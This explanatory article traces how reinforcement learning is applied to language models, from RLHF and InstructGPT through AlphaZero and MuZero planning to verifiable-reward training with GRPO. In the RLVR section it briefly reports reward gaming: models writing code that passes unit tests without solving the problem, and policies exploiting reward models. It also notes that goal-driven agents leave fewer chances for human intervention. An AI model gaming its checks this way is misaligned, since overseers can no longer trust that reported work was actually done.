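# Reinforcement learning for long tasks, memory and planning in language models

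## Reinforcement learning, language models and the argument for joining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it gets most of its ability by imitating text that people wrote. The two fields developed largely separately. Reinforcement learning produced AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind programs that reached superhuman play at Go and chess by playing against themselves and looking ahead. ChatGPT and its successors, which can discuss almost any subject, came from imitating text. Many researchers have since argued that using reinforcement learning more fully could let language models carry out long tasks, remember past attempts and plan.

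### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) describes feeding the model the words x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and adjusting it until its outputs reproduce x₂, x₃, x₄ and so on, which is the same text shifted by one place. A mask hides the later words so that the model cannot copy the answer.

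At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth. To write new text, the trained model picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it produces an end signal.

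Nothing in this procedure defines a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and the calendar of 2009. All of it is plausible web text, which is what the model was trained to produce. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same network further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

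### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Lambert explains the basic terms with a household thermostat. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here a room temperature of 65°F. The *action* is what the agent can do in response, which is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that follows the action, 1 if the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. A thermostat's policy can be a short rule ("on below 70, off above"), while in modern systems the policy is a neural network. The world also responds to the agent's actions, here by the room warming or cooling depending on what the thermostat did.

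One attempt at a task from start to end is an *episode*, its record of actions and observations is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. The horizon matters because of cold mornings. In a room at 50°F the heater must run for many steps before the first reward arrives, and a rule that looked only at the next reward would see no difference between on and off. The agent therefore maximises the *return*, the total reward over the episode, usually with a discount on what comes later:

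r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of an immediate one.

Much of reinforcement learning deals with that delay. A *value function* estimates how much future reward to expect from a given state. A room at 67°F has a higher value than a room at 50°F, though neither yields any reward yet. *Credit assignment* means working out which actions caused the result. If the room overshoots to 75°F, the mistake may have been made several decisions earlier.

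### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to chat models at large scale in a much reduced form called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Others copied the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started from the pretrained model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors and followed three steps.

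In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model still learned by predicting the next token, but from better text.

The second step turned human taste into a number. For a set of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own replies from best to worst. (A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which makes this a cheap way to collect data.) On these comparisons the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single score r(x, y). For each pair the training minimises

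−log σ( r(x, better reply) − r(x, worse reply) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is that a gap in score corresponds to the odds that a person would prefer one reply to the other. A lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time.

Only the third step is reinforcement learning. The model wrote replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards replies that scored well. For each reply it tried to increase

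r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drift. If the new policy makes some reply ten times as likely as the old one did, that reply loses 2.3β points. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.

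The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised too strongly against it produces text that scores well but reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose judgements they had not been trained on about 70% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

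The method worked very well for its purpose. Labellers preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT, which had 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of that GPT-3.

### One reply, one score

Unlike the thermostat example, RLHF leaves most of the reinforcement learning framework unused. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit in a casino. It presents a random customer prompt, takes one reply, gives a reward and ends the episode. The prompt is the state and the entire reply is the action. The reply does not affect which prompt comes next. According to Lambert's comparison, RLHF typically has no state changes in response to actions, as standard reinforcement learning does, and it gives one score to the whole reply,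 does not discount, and has a horizon of one.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) express the same contrast mathematically in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Preference training maximises E[r(a)], the expected score of a single action. Training a model as an agent maximises E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected discounted reward over a whole trajectory. The agent's actions change its environment, and it can observe only part of that environment.

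David Silver, who had a central part in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, are the best-known critics of the reduced form of reinforcement learning used in RLHF. In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they write that RLHF side-stepped the need for value functions by calling on human experts. InstructGPT did have a value function, which PPO used across the tokens of a reply. But that function only estimated reward up to the end of the reply, so the criticism largely holds.

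The larger omission is that the training ignores what happens when someone follows the model's advice. If a user asks for a plan to cure bad sleep, a labeller rates how sensible the plan sounds, and the training doesn't use any information about whether anybody slept better. Silver and Sutton call such ratings human prejudgement, and they contrast an expert who rates a cake recipe with a person who eats the cake. They worry that these ratings limit how good the model can become, because if a plan is better than the labeller realises, the labeller marks it down and the model learns to avoid it.

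Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, took a milder view in *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 podcast interview with Patel. He pointed out that human raters live in the world, so their ratings give the model some contact with reality. Both observations can be true, because ratings can reflect what people already know about sleep but not what this particular plan did.

### The argument in premises

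The case for going further has many authors and no canonical statement. Put together from its main advocates, it runs roughly like this:

1. A model that imitates people can draw only on what people have produced, and the supply of useful human data is running out.
2. An agent that acts and observes the results makes its own data, and the data improve as the agent does.
3. In games, learning from self-made experience combined with planning went beyond the best human play.
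4. The game programs lacked general knowledge, and language models have it.
5. So a language model that learns by reinforcement from its own long experience should come to plan over long horizons and build up lasting memory.

Silver and Sutton make a weaker and a stronger argument about the limits of human data. The weaker one is that most high-quality sources have been used up or soon will be, and that progress from supervised learning alone is demonstrably slowing, though they offer no measurements of the slowdown. The stronger one is that human data doesn't contain theorems nobody has discovered. Even so, a model trained to imitate people might find such a theorem by combining known ideas in a way no person had tried.

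AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems in formal mathematics, is a good example of learning from self-generated data. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. It could learn from them because a formal proving system checked the steps. Most of what people ask of a chat model has no such checker, and a model that trains on its own unchecked output may just reinforce its own mistakes.

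Reinforcement learning's success in games is beyond dispute, but its advocates acknowledge that what this implies for other problems is much less clear. Silver and Sutton concede that the kind of agent that succeeded in games never made the leap from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind had chosen games partly because their rewards are easy to specify. He said real-world goals can be a lot harder to specify, although he thought scientific problems usually allow a specifiable reward.

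Hassabis makes the clearest case for using general knowledge. He saw no theoretical reason why a system could not learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero did, but he thought it made no sense to ignore the knowledge already on the web. He bet that the eventual system would have a large pretrained model as one component, with planning on top. He also argued that a player with a richer model of the game needs less searching. He estimated that a traditional chess engine looks at perhaps millions of possibilities per move, AlphaZero at tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. A language model that predicted the world well could therefore make planning practical outside games, provided that skill at predicting text carries over to predicting what an action will do.

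The argument is weakest in the step to lasting memory. A Go player can see almost everything needed to choose the next move on the board, and every game starts fresh, so a program can become superhuman at Go without recalling any particular game it has played. The successes in games are therefore a precedent for planning but hardly one for memory. The case for memory has to rest on a separate idea, that an agent with one long unbroken life would need to remember and would therefore learn to.

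Lambert describes a rival account of what reinforcement learning does to a language model, which he calls the elicitation view. In this view, pretraining fixes most of a model's potential and later training brings it out. If this view were fully correct, a fuller kind of reinforcement learning would make language models more usable without giving them new kinds of abilities. Lambert expects the view to hold only where the later training is light, and companies now use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

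### Who holds the argument, and what they are building

The argument stems partly from an essay Sutton published in 2019. Its "bitter lesson", as retold in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, is that the big advances in AI have come from systems that learn with massive computation and little built-in human knowledge. By June 2023, the idea of joining reinforcement learning with language models had reached a product, Google's Gemini, which was then in training. Hassabis said one could think of it as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, Gemini would borrow reinforcement learning and tree search, which expands and scores possible sequences of actions, for planning and problem-solving.

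When TIME asked Hassabis the same year how Gemini would differ from earlier models, he said that his teams were also thinking about planning and memory but were in the "earliest exploratory stages". He suggested a modest role for memory, as a store of facts against which a model could check a claim before making it. Nearly three years later, in April 2026, he still counted continual learning (improvement from experience after training would normally have ended), memory and reasoning among the problems that researchers had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

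Silver and Sutton give the most complete version of the thesis. They expect the next generation of agents to differ from chat models in four ways.

- **Streams.** An agent would live through one long course of experience, where a chat model has short conversations that leave little or nothing behind. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for months and adjusts its advice.
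- **Grounded actions and observations.** It would run code, operate a computer, steer a telescope or control a laboratory robot, as well as exchange text with people.
- **Grounded rewards.** Its reward would come from measured effects, such as exam results for a language tutor, and no longer from an expert's opinion of the lesson.
- **Planning from experience.** It would learn a *world model*, a predictor of what the environment will do after an action. The health assistant could then estimate what recommending a gym would do to the user's heart rate before it recommended one.

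Silver and Sutton support the last of these with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might explain them in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that can't do this will repeat the beliefs of its time. They accept that agents with their own long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that machines that think less like humans may be harder to interpret.

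Hassabis and Silver disagree about how much to keep of what people have written. Hassabis wants to build on it, while Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that runs out, in remarks that Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reprinted in April 2026. Silver left DeepMind at the start of 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". This is more radical than joining reinforcement learning to a language model, because its goal is to outgrow the language model.

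The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the company works in secrecy, all this is evidence of what investors and engineers believe, but not yet evidence that the approach works.

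Other researchers have founded companies on related ideas. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation and regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence to look for approaches beyond today's language models. According to The Decoder's report on Silver's departure, many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can still improve a great deal. Researchers who favor language models still use reinforcement learning, though. In a survey drawing on more than five hundred recent works, Zhang and colleagues treat planning, memory and tool use as skills that reinforcement learning can train into an existing language model.

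### What long tasks, memory and planning would add

The three abilities at issue are easiest to tell apart on a single job. For example, a small firm might want to move its accounts to new software. A chat model trained only with pretraining and RLHF can explain how to do it.

The model could do the job itself if it could carry out *long-horizon tasks*, whose success depends on many successive actions and becomes clear only late. It would export the records, convert them, compare the totals and go back if they disagree. This would take hundreds of actions, and the only result that counts is whether the books balance at the end.

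*Memory* would let a language model do a second job better than the first. A model can take into account only the text in its *context window*, and it normally loses what happened in a conversation once the conversation ends. With *episodic memory*, a store of particular past experiences, it could recall that last month's export had left out the refunds without warning. With continual learning, the lesson would change the network, so the model wouldn't need to look it up.

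*Planning* would happen before the model moved any records. The model would predict the results of converting everything at once and of trying one quarter's records on a copy, then choose between them. A chat model can write out a plan, often a reasonable one, because it has read many plans. Planning in the stronger sense means that the model's prediction of what will happen can change which plan it picks.

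## How AlphaZero and MuZero learn by planning

The main precedent for planning comes from three DeepMind programs that appeared between 2017 and 2019. Their predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began its training by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October 2017, started from random moves instead. Two months later, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero then planned without being given the rules of the games it played. All three programs use planning both to choose moves and to learn. The network guides a search, then learns largely by imitating the search's results.

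### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first is a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and this is the policy. The second is a single number v, which estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, and this is the value function. The weights are random at first, so neither output means anything. The loop that improves them comes from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero keeps it almost unchanged:

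1. In each position, a tree search uses p and v to look ahead and returns a better set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program picks a move according to π, playing both sides, until the game ends.
3. The rules of the game supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training shifts p towards π and v towards z, and the improved network plays the next games.

The last step minimises this loss for each stored position:

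(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the network put v at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. In the second term, πₐ is the search's probability for move a, pₐ is the network's, and the sum runs over all moves. A language model in pretraining minimises the same kind of quantity, but its target is the next token of a human text instead of the search's probabilities. The third term keeps the network's weights, θ, small so that the network doesn't just memorise its training games, and k is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero).

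### How the search chooses what to examine

No program can examine every continuation of a chess or Go position, so the search has to be selective. AlphaZero uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and every move leads to a branch. The search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training and 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's. Each simulation starts at the root and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. Its p becomes the starting probabilities for the new branches, and its v travels back up the path, where it enters the running average of every move that led there. (The sign flips at alternate levels, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.)

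At each branching point, the simulation follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far through the move. P is the prior, the probability the network gave the move before any search. The search has tried this move n times, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term of the formula is large for a move with a high prior that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

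In one example, a position has three moves, c = 1.5, and values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search has made 15 visits so far, and √15 is about 3.87.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

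The next simulation tries the third move, even though it has the lowest prior and the lowest average, because a single visit is weak evidence. If the move leads to a lost position, with value 0, its average drops to 0.20 and its visits rise to two, so its score falls to 0.60. The second move then has the highest score, 0.91 against 0.77 for the first, so the search tries it next. If the third move instead leads to a position worth 0.8, its score is 1.00 and the search tries it again.

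### Why search improves the policy

When the simulations are finished, AlphaZero ignores the scores and counts the visits. The probability πₐ is proportional to the number of visits that move a received. (AlphaGo Zero used these proportions for the first 30 moves of a training game, for variety, and then almost always played the most visited move.)

If the averages in the example stayed at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.20 for 800 simulations, the formula would give the three moves roughly 280, 498 and 22 visits. The second move would get 62% of the visits, and training would then raise the network's probability for it from 30% towards 62%. As the network came to match the search in this position, the second term of the loss would fall from about 1.04 to 0.76.

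The search's move probabilities are usually better than the network's original ones. The network evaluated only the root position, while the search combined the network's evaluations of hundreds of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Some of those positions are finished games, which the rules score exactly. After training, the network can produce in one evaluation something close to what previously took 800. The next search starts from these better priors, so its simulations explore better lines of play. This repeated improvement is called policy iteration and dates back to work from 1960.

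Search also eases credit assignment. Each game gives a single result, z, for many moves, and a player can win despite several bad ones. A network that learned only from z would have to average over a huge number of games to find out which moves had helped. The search gives every position its own target, a probability for each move, so the network can learn good moves even from a lost game.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem. Roughly, the problem is to choose move probabilities that maximise expected value, minus a penalty for departing from the network's priors. This penalty resembles the drift penalty in RLHF, but in AlphaZero it weakens as the number of simulations grows, so a long search can overrule a bad prior.

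The search is not guaranteed to improve on the network's choices. If the value estimates are badly wrong, it will give bad moves higher probabilities than the network did. Training the value function on real results limits this problem by correcting errors that lose games. Averaging many estimates during the search also helps, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Traditional chess programs instead pass the best or worst value up the tree, which tends to carry the largest error to the top.

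### What self-play achieved

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo Zero for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the original match. During training it rediscovered many standard corner sequences from human play and later dropped some of them for new ones. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, even though they are among the first things human beginners learn.

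For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network to predict the moves in human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. This supports the premise that imitation limits how strong a program can get, though the result is slightly less impressive than it looks because the human games came from amateurs.

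A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, was much stronger with search than without it. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, so with a gap of 2,130 points the network alone would practically never beat the full program. Still, its rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. Training had moved much of the planning done in earlier searches into the network's weights.

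AlphaZero showed that the method also worked for chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of random exploration. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, which fits Hassabis's point that a better model needs less search.

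AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a speed that depended on having 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generate games. The full chess run took nine hours and used 44 million games.

Each game also needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, but the learning algorithm and network design carry over. AlphaZero is thus general in a different sense from a language model, which handles many subjects with one set of weights.

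### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on a simulator that contains the rules of the game. Each time the search tries a move, the simulator produces the new position, lists the legal replies and detects the end of the game. Outside games, few problems come with such a simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a model that MuZero learns from play. The model consists of three neural networks.

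- The *representation* function h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a block of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The *dynamics* function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction* function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

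The superscript k counts imagined steps. To plan, MuZero applies h once to what it has observed, then uses g to step forward through imagined actions and f to evaluate the resulting states. The tree search is much the same as before, with hidden states in place of board positions.

MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and move probabilities, but not the next board or screen. Its training doesn't require hidden states to match the real situation, so the model can leave out video game scenery that has no effect on the score. Earlier world models were often trained to predict every pixel, which used up much of their capacity on irrelevant detail and made large searches too slow. MuZero's model only has to be *value-equivalent*, meaning that a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment.

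In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a stored game, computes the hidden state at its start, and feeds g the next five actions that it really took. At each step it compares its three predictions with what happened. The loss adds up the errors:

Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + k′‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to 5, θ again stands for the weights and k′ is a small constant. (At k = 0 there is no reward to predict.) The target for the policy is the search's visit counts, as in AlphaZero. In board games the target for the value is the final result.

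Atari games can last half an hour, so waiting for the end would be slow. There the value target is

uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

where u is the reward the game really paid, γ is the discount (0.997), and ν is the search's own estimate of the value ten steps later. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. It lets the program learn from the middle of an episode, at the risk of passing on errors in ν.

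MuZero did without the game's rules only inside its search. It still trained on real games, where the game environment enforced the rules and supplied the rewards. It also received a list of legal moves for the actual position, though not for positions it imagined during the search.

### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly outperformed it in Go with a smaller network. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its learned model also worked for much longer searches. With ten seconds per move, it was as strong as AlphaZero's search with the perfect simulator.

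The other test was a standard set of 57 Atari games, which researchers score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. MuZero's median score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%, both records at the time, and it beat the human tester in 51 of the 57 games. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

Later versions needed far less data. MuZero Reanalyze, from the same paper, searches stored games again with the latest network, so that old experience yields new targets. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached human level on a smaller set of 26 games after two hours of play. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, EfficientZero adds a loss term that trains the model to predict a hidden state for the next step that matches the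 one it computes from the next real observation. This lets the model learn from every step, including the many without any reward.

| Program | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | over 10 years | 2,041% (57 games) |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | about 39 days | 731% (57 games) |
| EfficientZero | about 400,000 | about 2 hours | 116% (26 games) |

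EfficientZero's scores varied widely around the median, and it beat the human tester in only 14 of the 26 games. Still, DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, used 500 times as much data to reach a median of 96% on the same games.

MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, and random play almost never gets that far. A program that never receives a reward learns a model in which no action leads to one. The search then has no reason to prefer any branch, so more planning doesn't help. MuZero also scored 0 on Pitfall!, against 6,464 for the human tester, and 0.4 on Venture, against 1,188. DeepMind's later program Agent57, whose training added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, did much better on such games.

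This failure matters for long tasks in general because search can improve a policy only where the value function already distinguishes better situations from worse ones. The value function can learn to do that only after some attempts have succeeded.

### Which parts of the planning matter

MuZero uses search to compute its training targets, to choose the actions that produce its training data, and to choose actions in the final test. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off separately on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that random play is 0% and the full MuZero is 100%.

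| Where MuZero uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (looks one step ahead for its targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Planning helps mostly during training. A network trained with search usually loses little when the search is removed afterwards. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, in which the program swings up a jointed pendulum. The Go result fits with the large Elo gap in AlphaGo Zero, because Go depends unusually heavily on working out exact sequences of moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier found that extra search kept making MuZero stronger at Go, but that in Atari the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move.

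Hamrick and colleagues also found that the search rarely needed to be deep. Looking just two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Planning may be less important than people think, or these standard tests may not require much of it. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, at least for several of the tasks.

To test the common argument that planning should help in new situations, where habits fail, the team trained agents on between 5 and 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and then put them in unfamiliar ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but more simulations made play much worse. Search with the exact simulator helped more, though even then the agents played much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. The simulator could predict the result of any move, but the search still relied on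 a policy and a value function that had not been trained on the new mazes. A better world model alone would therefore not make an agent good at unfamiliar tasks.

### How far the learned model generalises

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 agents on three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout). They compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with every further step, even for the agent's usual behaviour. The errors were largest for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

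This is awkward for planning, which is most useful when it finds a good action the policy would have missed. To test how serious the problem was, He and colleagues removed the network's priors and let the search explore all actions equally. They also replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model, so the search depended entirely on the model's accuracy. This search worked with the true simulator, but with the learned model it worked only partly on the pole task and failed completely on the other two.

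With the priors restored, planning with the learned model improved on the policy in two of the three tasks, but by much less than planning with the true simulator. The priors evidently save search effort in MuZero, as they do in AlphaZero, and also keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is reliable. MuZero's planning is therefore good at refining the agent's current behavior but poor at discovering something very different. Small improvements can still add up to a large change, because each improved policy collects new data, which makes the model more accurate in the situations that policy reaches.

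In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked why MuZero plays so well with such an inaccurate model. They trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures stayed recognisable for many imagined moves before blurring. In Atari games they deteriorated much sooner, and small moving objects such as the ball often disappeared first. But the errors in the value estimates did not simply accumulate. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average over a branch was more accurate than a typical single estimate. In Pong, the errors stayed within a fixed range.

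Averaging did not stop play from getting worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once Guei and colleagues increased the search to thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found only a slight decline in Atari with very long searches. The results may differ because Guei and colleagues used much smaller networks.

### The conditions behind these successes

AlphaZero had the exact rules. Silver and colleagues listed perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things AlphaGo Zero was given, and the search used that knowledge at every simulated move. MuZero's search could do without the rules because real play was so easy to generate that MuZero could collect 20 billion frames. The small firm with accounts to move has neither an exact simulator of the job nor millions of sets of accounts for an agent to practise on.

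Games can also restart instantly, a loss does no harm, and thousands of copies can run at once. The tree search relies on similar resets, returning to the same position hundreds of times to try different moves. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try the alternative unless someone has built a copy of the environment for it.

The score was also unambiguous. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and an Atari game displays its points. Even Go needed some care, because the scoring rules people use are not well defined for a game that stops early, so training used a stricter set of rules. In two-player games, self-play also gives the program an opponent of exactly its own strength at every stage. Most work has no opponent, so the difficulty of the tasks has to come from somewhere else.

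Finally, these systems had few actions to choose from. An Atari controller allows at most 18, and AlphaGo Zero's network chose among 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. With 800 or 1,600 simulations, a search can try every plausible move several times. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a single useful action, such as a command or an email, may take dozens of tokens. Later versions of MuZero loosened some of these restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning* describes Sampled MuZero, which handles very large or continuous sets of actions, and Stochastic MuZero, which handles games of chance such as backgammon, though both still learn from a clear numerical reward.

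## What training on checkable answers added to language models

In 2024 and 2025, developers began using automatic checks, instead of a model of human preferences, to score language models' answers during reinforcement learning. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits questions whose answers a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result, code with unit tests, or a formal proof. RLVR produced the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It is also closer than RLHF to the way AlphaZero learned. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable.

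### Replacing the reward model with a check

In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, Lambert contrasts requests that have a checkable answer with requests that don't. If someone asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, no single answer is right, so RLHF needs a reward model trained on people's preferences. If someone asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can pick out the final number and give a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. If someone asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, a program can run the code and test whether the tenth number is 55. The algorithm that updates the network can be the same one used in RLHF.

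Checking answers exactly avoids the scoring errors that a policy learns to exploit in a reward model. Models can still exploit a badly written check, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The check usually covers only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out still earns the full reward. As in RLHF, each episode has one question, one reply and one score, but the reply now contains the reasoning and may be thousands of tokens long.

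### One training step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best-known algorithm for this training. It does without the value function that InstructGPT's algorithm, PPO, relied on, and instead compares several attempts at the same question with one another:

1. The current model writes a group of G answers, sampling its tokens at random so that the answers differ.
2. The check gives each answer a reward, r₁ to r_G.
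3. Each answer receives an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

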